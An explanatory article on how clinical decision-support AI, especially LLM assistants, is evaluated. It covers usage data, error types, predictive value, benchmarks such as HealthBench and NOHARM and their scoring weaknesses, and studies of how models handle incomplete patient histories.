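# Evaluating clinical decision-support AI: safety benchmarks, escalation to clinicians and patient outcomes

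## Clinical decision-support AI and what counts as safe

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or recommendations about an individual's care. It predates modern AI. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that used several hundred if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a blinded comparison, specialists rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty, but no hospital ever used it routinely.

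For decades afterwards, most CDS did simpler tasks, such as warning a prescriber that two drugs interact. That changed with large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from text and produce written answers, including medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the most rapidly adopted CDS tools in history. Whether such a tool is judged safe depends a good deal on whether evaluators look at its answers, what clinicians do with them, or how patients fare. Clinicians may ignore good advice, and patients may do no better even when clinicians follow it.

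### Kinds of tool

A risk score turns data in a patient's record into a number, and an alert interrupts a clinician when the number crosses a threshold. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the company Epic's health-record software. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and other entries to repeatedly recalculate how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital chooses the score that triggers a warning to staff.

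Image-reading software looks for disease in scans and photographs. LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, checks pictures of the retina for damage from diabetes. A primary care clinic takes the pictures, and if they are clear enough, the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in a year. No specialist has to look at the pictures first.

LLM assistants answer clinicians' questions in prose. OpenEvidence is the most popular in the United States. It is a clinical retrieval system, an LLM product that first searches medical literature or guidelines and then bases its answer on what it finds. Typically, a physician describes a patient's profile and other conditions and asks what to do. The company licenses articles from leading journals. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which retells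 an NBC News report, the core product is free to anyone with a US clinician's licence number, and advertising from drug and device companies pays for it. Hughes (2026) reported on 4 December, in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, that OpenEvidence now also offers US hospitals free system-wide integration with their health records.

Other chatbots question patients directly. In January 2026 Utah allowed one, from Doctronic, to renew prescriptions. It asks about the patient's symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The software then checks for warning signs and drug interactions and, if it finds none, sends the order straight to a pharmacy, usually for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply (Medical Economics, 2026). When something looks unusual, it defers to a clinician. This is an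 example of escalation, which means passing a case, or the decision in it, from the AI to a clinician or to emergency care. When the Axios reporter tried the service, the chatbot refused the refill and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor.

### How widely clinicians use LLM tools

The best figures for 2026 come from OpenEvidence's own logs. A study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published in *JAMA* in October, covered about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used the service. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of all queries, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

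*When the answer will be there* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the study, adds that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence and that 556,200 of the users were physicians. In May the company had told NBC News that about 650,000 physicians used the product, somewhat more than the published count. Clinicians often asked about matters outside their own specialty, with the share of such questions ranging from 35% to 88% across specialties. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where it is less concerning because emergency physicians see every kind of illness.

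Surveys give higher numbers because their questions are broader. In the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of physicians reported using AI at work, up from 38% in 2023, but that includes software that writes up notes. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* put the share who use AI to summarise research and standards of care, which is closer to decision support, at 39%. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in November that more than half of US physicians told Doximity, a professional network that offers its own AI tools, that they use AI daily. These numbers measure different things, but they suggest that using LLMs for advice is no longer a niche habit among American doctors.

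### Errors, harms and outcomes

An error of omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, and an error of commission is an inappropriate recommendation. Wu and colleagues illustrate both with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection. Good advice would include a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and an explanation of which symptoms should bring the patient back. Leaving any of these out is an error of omission, while prescribing an opioid for the pain, ordering a needless scan or sending the patient to an emergency department is an error of commission.

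Omissions are harder to notice because an incomplete answer can read like a complete one. Since they can also cause harm, limiting what a tool says does not make it safe. Wu and colleagues stress that the harm of AI advice must be compared with that of the alternative, and that doing nothing also causes serious harm where patients wait months for a specialist.

Potential harm, which experts judge would probably follow if someone acted on the advice, can differ widely from actual harm. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, an opinion paper by Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), cites a study of an LLM tool in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted them wholly or partly in 59% of those cases, or about one in 22 of all encounters. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result.

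That is only partly reassuring, because many illnesses in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and rare harms may not show up without a large number of cases. As a rule of thumb, if a study finds no harm after 100 adopted errors, the true rate of harm could still be about 3 in 100. Ratings of potential harm can identify dangers that a small study would miss, but they depend on the raters' judgement.

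Researchers similarly distinguish process measures from patient outcomes. A process measure records what clinicians did, such as how soon a patient with sepsis got antibiotics or how good the treatment plan was. A patient outcome records what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. Studies tend to use process measures largely because they usually need fewer patients to detect a difference. A simple randomised trial needs about 350 patients in each group to detect a rise in correct treatment from 60% to 70%, but nearly 11,000 in each to detect a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5%. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect.

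A process measure is a fair substitute for measuring patients' health when earlier trials have shown that the process helps patients. For a new kind of advice, we may not yet know whether it does.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three measures describe how accurately a tool flags patients with a given illness. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, the measure a busy nurse notices, is the share of flags that are correct.

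Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and wrongly flags 98 of the 980 others.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not seriously ill | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 flags, 18 are correct, a positive predictive value of about 15%. Staff who answer every alarm will find nothing seriously wrong five times out of six and may well start to ignore alarms. If the tool decides where patients go, the 98 false alarms are over-triage (more urgent care than the condition requires) and the two missed patients are under-triage (less urgent care than it requires).

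The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common the illness is. On a ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, the same tool would flag 180 of them and 80 other patients, so 69% of its flags would be right. This is one reason a figure from one hospital may not hold in another. For half of the flags to be right in the original group, without missing more seriously ill patients, the tool would need a specificity of about 98%.

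Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, can be very misleading here. The tool in the table classifies 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. A tool that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly but miss all 20 patients it should have flagged.

Wu and colleagues apply the same calculations to written advice by treating each recommendation as a flag. Recall, their equivalent of sensitivity, falls when an answer omits actions the patient needs, and precision, the equivalent of positive predictive value, falls when it includes actions the patient should not have.

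### What the clinician does

"A doctor is involved" can describe different arrangements. In one, a clinician decides every case and the AI only makes suggestions. In another, the AI acts and a clinician audits all or a sample of its decisions, usually afterwards. In a third, no clinician is involved unless the system escalates the case.

Utah's plan for Doctronic moves from the tightest of these arrangements towards the loosest. According to Healthesystems, a physician in the twelve-month pilot reviews renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, and reviews those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. (Medical Economics and Axios both report the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug.) After the early reviews, the system may handle refills on its own.

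The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It worried, among other things, that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. A renewal can pass every check for drug interactions and still be wrong if the patient needed the treatment reassessed. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal.

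A clinician who decides every case can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the patient, but may miss it because of time pressure or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An audit after the fact can protect later patients but comes too late for the one whose prescription has already gone out. With no clinician present, safety depends on the system recognising cases it should not handle. Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move towards auditing anyway, because clinicians cannot keep reviewing every output as the volume grows.

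### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

For AI advice to improve someone's health, several things have to go right in turn. The table shows them for the urinary infection from earlier. Nitrofurantoin is a common first-line antibiotic for this infection, but it works poorly in people with failing kidneys.

| Step | How it can fail | Studies that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The right information goes in | Nobody mentions the patient's kidney disease | Tests with missing details; studies in which real users describe the problem |
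| The advice is right | The AI recommends the wrong drug | Benchmarks, which score answers to prepared cases |
| Someone reads it | The clinician skims past the warning about kidneys | Experiments with clinicians on prepared cases; usage logs |
| Someone acts on it | The clinician prescribes something else out of habit | Experiments, for what clinicians say they would do; studies in working clinics, for what they do |
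| The action changes the course of the illness | The bacteria resist the drug, or the infection was clearing anyway | Trials that measure patient outcomes |

If each of the five steps went right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would go right only 59% of the time. In practice, a good clinician catches a bad answer or asks for the missing detail, so a failure at one step can be corrected. The calculation also leaves out cases where the tool makes no difference because it recommends what the clinician was going to do anyway.

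Losses at the early steps can be large. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public with three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). Given the written scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of them. When participants described the problem to a model themselves, they identified the condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without an AI. The models often named the right condition during the conversation, but participants left it out of their final decision, so the loss came partly from what they told the models and partly from what they took from the replies. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a benchmark that supplies a complete case could not have detected the problem in any of them.

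Clinicians also lose information that AI gives them. Wu and colleagues had physicians consult an LLM on prepared cases and found that they often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Because such experiments have no patients to treat, they can measure effects on written plans but not on patient outcomes.

Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a systematic review that covered 4,609 studies of LLMs in medicine up to late 2025, of which 19 were randomised trials that used real-world data. Even a randomised trial may measure only the process of care, not patient outcomes.

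## Benchmarks that score potential harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and rules for marking the answers, so that researchers can compare models. Most medical benchmarks give the model a prewritten case and check whether its advice is right. For a long time, this meant checking whether the model chose the correct option or named the correct disease. Some newer benchmarks score potential harm instead.

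### Exams and diagnostic cases

The best-known medical test for LLMs, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions from doctors' licensing exams. It no longer separates the leading models, which score above 90%. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin became the first to reach 100%, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026), published the same day, describes mistakes that University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers found in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose. The researchers probably tested an older model than Darwin, but one model could produce both results, because exam questions list the right answer among a few options, while a doctor asking about a drug needs the model to supply the dose.

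Wu and colleagues compared models' safety scores on the first version of their harm benchmark, NOHARM (December 2025), with their scores on other tests. MedQA scores had no significant correlation with safety scores. Two general AI benchmarks correlated more strongly, one made of hard science questions (r = 0.61) and one based on users' votes (r = 0.64), but each leaves about 60% of the variation in safety scores unexplained.

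Real patients are a harder test than exam questions. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared physicians with o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that works through a problem before answering. The researchers randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two senior physicians listed possible diagnoses from the written record. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing who had written them, and mostly could not tell when asked to guess.

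At triage, when staff knew least, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), compared with 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the two physicians. By admission to a ward, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The same researchers also tested an early version of o1 on written cases. Its median score was 89% on five cases about treatment and next steps, while physicians using ordinary reference sources had scored 34% in an earlier study.

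These are strong results, and newer models probably do better. An earlier draft by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, and the *Science* version dropped the word "superhuman". But a model can get the top diagnosis right and still suggest needless tests that put the patient at risk, as Brodeur pointed out in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*. Brodeur and colleagues also note that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis.

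An average also doesn't show which diagnoses a model misses. Two models that each miss 5% get the same score, even if one misses sprains and the other heart attacks. On a set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included, and on this measure the model was not significantly better than the physicians. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the emergency results did not include an analysis of where or for whom the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among old people or those with unusual symptoms without changing the headline figure.

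### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. The most prominent medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. It has 5,000 multi-turn conversations and 48,562 separate criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer should avoid. An OpenAI LLM judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. At release, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%.

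Rubric scoring captures far more than a multiple-choice test, but points earned for one quality can still make up for points lost on another. Suppose a rubric for a man with crushing chest pain gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining the likely causes and 4 for advice on preventing heart disease. An answer that covers causes and prevention but never mentions an ambulance would score 50%, the same as a much better answer that says only "call an ambulance". HealthBench reduces this problem by reporting emergency referrals as a separate theme.

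Most of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic. In 2026 OpenAI followed it with HealthBench Professional, which uses real chats by clinicians.

Some safety tests rate the harmfulness of the whole answer instead. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* also describes PatientSafetyBench, which has 466 short questions from patients. An LLM judge scores the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The benchmark's five categories are dangerous advice, overconfident or wrong diagnosis, unlicensed practice, misinformation and discrimination. These all concern what a reply says, so one that leaves out a vital medical test could easily pass.

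### How NOHARM scores an answer

NOHARM scores errors of omission and commission on the same scale. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 electronic consultations from Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question and the specialist answers from the patient's chart. Three physicians picked 149 that had enough detail and clinical importance, then changed incidental facts to keep the patients from being identified. Specialists reviewed these cases and filled in missing details or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of them. The benchmark includes only cases that every reviewer approved, 100 in total, with ten in each of ten specialties. Each case also has ten variants that change some background fact without, in the specialists' view, changing the right advice.

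The researchers then had eight LLMs propose good and bad actions that a model might recommend for each case. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 options, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

Actions rated 7 to 9 are ones the patient needs, and leaving them out could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm. Actions rated 1 to 3 are ones the patient should not have, and carrying them out could cause severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 have uncertain benefit. A severe rating requires all three raters to agree, and otherwise it drops to moderate.

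In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of the immunotherapy drug nivolumab. Her next dose is two weeks away and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the judge found no errors. Wu and colleagues' example of a weaker response came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which called a cautious repeat infusion reasonable and described how to give it.

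Models answer in their own words, so an LLM judge picks out the actions in each answer and matches them to the rated options, and a second LLM pass corrects mistakes. A partly matching action, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit. Mild, moderate and severe options then carry weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain ones get a third of a point. With these weights, recall becomes the share of the appropriate weight that the answer covers, and precision the share of the answer's own weight that is appropriate. The main score, F1, combines them:

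F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both parts are high. In an invented case, a 62-year-old man has iron-deficiency anaemia with no obvious cause. He needs a colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer (weight 24), iron tablets (8) and a repeat blood count (1), for a total of 33. Each answer below also includes a vitamin B12 injection he does not need, a mild error with a weight of 1.

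| Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes all three needed actions | 33/33 = 1.00 | 33/34 = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Leaves out the iron tablets | 25/33 = 0.76 | 25/26 = 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Leaves out the colonoscopy | 9/33 = 0.27 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.42 |

Without weights, both incomplete answers would score 0.67, since each has two of the three needed actions and one needless one.

Under this formula, an omission always lowers F1 more than an inappropriate action of the same weight, because it also removes credit the answer would have earned. Suppose an answer includes all three needed actions and the injection, but also starts the man on a blood thinner that all three raters consider severely harmful. Its F1 is 0.73, well above the 0.42 for leaving out the colonoscopy. A hospital might well consider the blood thinner the worse mistake. This is one reason to look at the other main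 result, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error, which counts both answers equally.

The unanimity rule also has a large effect on scoring. If one of the three raters had given the colonoscopy an 8 instead of a 9, its weight would fall from 24 to 8. Leaving out the colonoscopy would then give an F1 of 0.67, and the case would no longer count towards severe harm. The rule keeps one alarmed rater from inflating the severe-harm rate, but it also misses some dangers that two of the three specialists saw.

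The weights count severe harm as 24 times as bad as mild harm, a ratio nobody measured. Wu and colleagues tried a grid of weights and chose the lowest ones in a region where small changes barely altered the ranking of models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it does not make the absolute score meaningful.

### Results of the 2026 version

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes another way to score harm, summarises the revised results for 20 LLMs and four clinical retrieval systems. Answers carried potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. LiSA, the retrieval system of the medical publisher AMBOSS, had the lowest rate, at 2.9%. Among general models, rates ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, according to *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus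 and MacCarthy, 2026).

Recommending nothing carried potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any model's. Recommending nothing can only cause harm by omission, so about 37 of the 100 cases contain an action that is severely harmful to leave out. In the other 63, a model could make a severe error only by recommending something dangerous. If four-fifths of the worst model's severe cases were omissions, it missed a critical action in roughly half of the cases that had one. The same rough calculation gives about one in five for GPT-5.5.

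Clinical retrieval systems as a group outperformed the general models. Part of the gap may come from instructions rather than medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues ran the models both with no special instructions and with a prompt asking for complete advice. General models performed best with the prompt, while many clinical systems did better without it, probably because their makers had already built in similar instructions. However, Vishwanath and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that general-purpose models outperformed specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks.

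### Changing figures and vendors' claims

Two sets of NOHARM figures are in circulation because the researchers thoroughly revised the benchmark in 2026. The patients and the number of ratings stayed the same.

| | December 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 31 | 20 general models, 4 clinical retrieval systems |
| Main score | Separate scores for safety, completeness and restraint | Severity-weighted F1 |
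| Cases with potential for severe harm | About 9% to 22% | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| The same for doing nothing | About 29% | 37% |
| Omissions among severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% |

In the row for doing nothing, the rate rises from 29% to 37%. Doing nothing cannot get better or worse from one year to the next, so the rise must come almost entirely from changes in the scoring. Llama 4 Maverick was one of five models that tied statistically for the lowest rate of severe harm in the 2025 version, but it came last in the 2026 version, although the model itself presumably did not change. Anyone who quotes a single harm rate for a model should therefore say which version it comes from, and should probably not rely on it too heavily.

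Several vendors, including Medscape, advertise their NOHARM results. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) announced that LiSA "ranks #1 again", with an F1 of 86.15%. Doximity announced that its assistant came first on the "real-world clinical sample", which seems to be a smaller test in which the researchers entered the 100 original cases into various products by hand. OpenEvidence (2026) advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" but advertised another finding from the same paper. Physicians who could use any tool chose OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses, more than all other outside chatbots combined, which is evidence of its popularity but not of its safety.

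AMBOSS had the highest score in the automated test, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the clinical retrieval systems in how often their answers carried potential for severe harm. The benchmark's 1,100 items include variants of the same cases, and a model that fails a case tends to fail its variants too. Given the correlations in the paper (0.5 to 0.85), the items hold about as much information as 115 to 185 unrelated cases. With 150 unrelated cases, a system whose true rate of such answers was 3% could easily score anywhere from 1% to 6%.

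### AI systems that review each other

A second model might catch something that the first model's advice leaves out. Suppose two models each miss a critical action in 10% of cases. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it in 1% of cases. If they miss it in the same cases, the second model won't catch any of the first one's misses. A second model that reviews poorly can also delete good advice.

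In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues had one or two more models revise a first model's answer, with instructions to avoid harm. The best three-model chains scored 8 percentage points higher on safety than the best single models. In the top chain, Llama 4 Scout, a fairly weak open model, wrote the first answer, then Gemini 2.5 Pro and LiSA revised it in turn.

The 2026 results are more modest. Wu and colleagues compared a model revising its own answer, one model revising another's, and a final model merging several independent answers. Teams did not always beat the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong final model. With the same final reviewer and team size, reviewing another model's work beat self-review by 2.6 points on average. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because models from different companies make partly different errors. They also see AI reviewers as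 a practical way to monitor clinical systems at scale. Their tests support this for written advice on prepared cases, provided the reviewer is good.

### Objections to the method

Wu and colleagues compared the LLM they used to grade other LLMs with three physicians on 1,410 decisions about whether an answer contained a given action. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the LLM judge and the physicians, and 0.78 among the physicians. Replacing the model that does the final check with one from another company barely changed the result. Claude and Gemini judges still rated OpenAI's models highest, so they did not simply favour their own makers' models.

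This is good evidence that the judge can match text to a list. But kappa is an average, so the judge could still do worse on the rare severe options. The judge's task is also narrow, because physicians have already decided what is harmful. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes having a panel of LLMs make that decision too, since physicians' ratings are slow and expensive. That would allow far more cases, but the panel would need much stronger validation than a judge that only matches text.

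The strict treatment of omissions is a more serious worry. If an answer implies an action without stating it, the judge often counts an omission. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a specialist writing to a colleague might leave unsaid. Wu and colleagues accept much of this but reply that the benchmark measures what could happen if a clinician took the answer as complete advice, that the prompt explicitly required completeness, and that the same strictness applies to every system. Leaving out whole categories of action, such as counselling, did not broadly change the rankings, and neither did penalising long answers, which might otherwise win by listing everything. These checks support the rankings better than the harm rates, because some of the "severe omissions" would cause no harm if the doctor already knew to arrange follow-up.

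With any public benchmark, a model may have been trained on the answers. The researchers published 30% of the cases in June 2026 and kept the rest private. To learn how cheating would affect scores, they pasted the public answers into one model's instructions and trained a second, small model on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they evaluated showed that pattern. The check would catch plain memorisation, but it would be less likely to catch a company that tuned its product to write the kind of long, complete plan the rubric rewards, because that would raise the score on private cases too.

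The raters mostly came from academic medical centres, where specialists and scans are readily available. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but cite the established rating method and the high agreement among raters. For 95.5% of the options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings fell within a three-point range. But specialists with similar training could agree with one another and still disagree with a rural family doctor. The cases are also mostly puzzling but not urgent, so the results may not apply to hospital wards or simple primary care visits.

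These objections raise the general question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only 53.4% had any evidence of validity. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Where the creators defined what they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives a medical example: a model that does well on exam questions may be credited with a doctor's expertise, though exams cover only a small part of what doctors do.

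NOHARM was not part of that review, but it does fairly well by the same standards. It defines harm, starts from real consultations and reports uncertainty. Its main weakness is sampling. Physicians chose cases for their detail and importance, so the share of cases with potential for severe harm does not estimate how often AI advice is dangerous in general. Wu and colleagues warn against reading it as a real-world event rate. Klaus and MacCarthy do something close to that when they write that GPT-5.5's health answers have the potential for severe harm almost one time in ten. But most people who ask a chatbot about their health are not asking it to replace a specialist on a difficult case. Wu and colleagues have also not shown that systems with higher scores harm fewer patients, which would be the most convincing evidence that the benchmark is valid.

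### Benchmarks built from guidelines

NOHARM's 100 cases took 29 physicians a great deal of work, and they may need updating as medical advice changes. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this work in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. The team, mostly at Google, started with 436 articles from BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference on diagnosis and treatment. An LLM turned each article into lists of diagnoses, tests and complications and a branching tree of treatments. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the tree has separate branches for unstable patients, who get an immediate electric shock, and stable patients, who get drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. The LLM then wrote a patient scenario for each branch or list item, and automated checks compared each scenario with the source article.

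The core benchmark has 3,200 scenarios, compared with NOHARM's 100 original cases. An LLM judge gives each answer one of four grades, from acceptable to a major deviation. The researchers calibrated the judge against physicians' ratings on 200 of the scenarios. The headline score is the share of answers graded acceptable, so it counts a minor slip the same as a dangerous one, although the researchers also report all four grades. NOHARM's score gives dangerous errors more weight than minor ones.

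Automation let the researchers test areas that NOHARM does not cover, with 630 scenarios about recently changed advice and 731 where American and international advice differ. Letting Google's Gemini models search the web raised adherence by 4.6 points on the updated advice and 4.2 points on the international advice, but by only 0.8 points on the core benchmark. Access to sources therefore seems to help most when a model's own knowledge is out of date or too focused on American advice. The results also suggest that search alone does not explain why clinical retrieval systems did so well on NOHARM. How a system uses its sources matters too, since Gemini consistently did better with condensed excerpts than with the full articles.

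The study achieves its scale by using LLMs for nearly every step. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, took the test and marked it, and the study included no other company's models. If a model misread a guideline, its error could become the "correct" answer. Guidelines are also an imperfect standard, as Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge, because clinicians often have good reasons to depart from them, such as a patient with several illnesses or a treatment the patient does not want. NOHARM's raters could consider such reasons for each patient.

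Guideline benchmarks can also test whether a model follows a recommendation as well as whether it recognises one. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from the guidelines of nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and wrote a conversation around each. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 recognised between 71.1% and 89.6% of the recommendations when a conversation contained them, but followed only 21.8% to 63.2% when they had to continue the conversation themselves. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most but followed only half, while GPT-5 recognised fewer and followed the most. A test of recognition alone would therefore have ranked DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more likely to give the recommended advice. Newer models may have narrowed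 the gap between recognition and adherence.

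## Tests with missing, misleading or changing information

Most of the benchmarks described so far give a model a finished case. Someone has already asked the patient the right questions, left out what didn't matter and written down the rest. Even NOHARM's variants change only background facts that don't affect the right advice. A model that would never have asked the decisive question loses no marks on such a test, because the case already includes the answer.

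Studies that use real patients' records often have the same weakness, because the AI reads information that clinicians have already written up. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinicians had written the triage notes that o1 read in Brodeur and colleagues' emergency study. Another system, tested on more than 500 emergency cases, took each patient's history from clinicians' discharge summaries, and its developers excluded cases with incomplete records.

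Sivanathan and colleagues imagine a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which suggests a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). A chatbot that doesn't ask how quickly the pain came on may list the bleed as a possibility but still advise against a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord) and suggest routine follow-up. A benchmark case would probably have mentioned the sudden onset in its first line.

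### Missing information

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested LLMs with simulated headache patients. They gave each patient one of 33 diagnoses, chose symptoms that met the international criteria for it, and filled in the other details at random. A simulated doctor then asked scripted questions, and an LLM wrote the patient's answers, which could be terse, rambling, anxious or in poor English.

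A complete transcript covered 40 clinical features. Others covered 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% (eight features). GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini read every transcript, listed possible diagnoses and made six decisions about tests, drugs and follow-up. For the three decisions about tests, the models could answer that it was too early to decide.

With a complete history, GPT-5.2's list included the right diagnosis in 97.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini's in 84.9%. The table compares complete histories with the shortest ones.

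| | GPT-5.2, complete | GPT-5.2, 20% | GPT-5-mini, complete | GPT-5-mini, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it could not yet decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Sent an emergency to routine follow-up or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |

The low rates in the first row are hard to judge alone because some decisions remain easy with few facts and nobody knows the ideal rate. The under-triage in the second row is more worrying. GPT-5.2 under-triaged 3 of 43 patients with a life- or sight-threatening condition when the history was complete, and 18 of 42 when it was shortest. The models also did not list more possible diagnoses when they had less information, though a cautious doctor might.

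GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, which is rarely appropriate for headache, 21.7% of the time with the shortest histories and 9.5% of the time with complete ones. Among patients with emergencies, GPT-5.2 under-triaged 23.5% of female patients and 7.3% of male patients.

The most alarming result is that, when transcripts contained 40% of the features or fewer, both models advised against lumbar puncture in every case of subarachnoid haemorrhage that usually calls for one. They did so even when they had listed the haemorrhage as a possibility. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 16 such cases across all transcript lengths, so this result is probably based on very few patients.

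Auger and Scott think the models treat unmentioned symptoms as absent, so without the typical signs of an emergency, the most probable diagnosis is a harmless one. This fits the results, but the experiment has important limits. The models read finished transcripts and could not question the patient, and the follow-up decision offered four levels of urgency with no option to ask for more information. Auger and Scott also removed facts at random, while real patients tend to leave out particular things, such as details that embarrass them or seem unimportant. They argue that doctors would respond to a sparse history with more questions and tests, but they did not give doctors the same transcripts.

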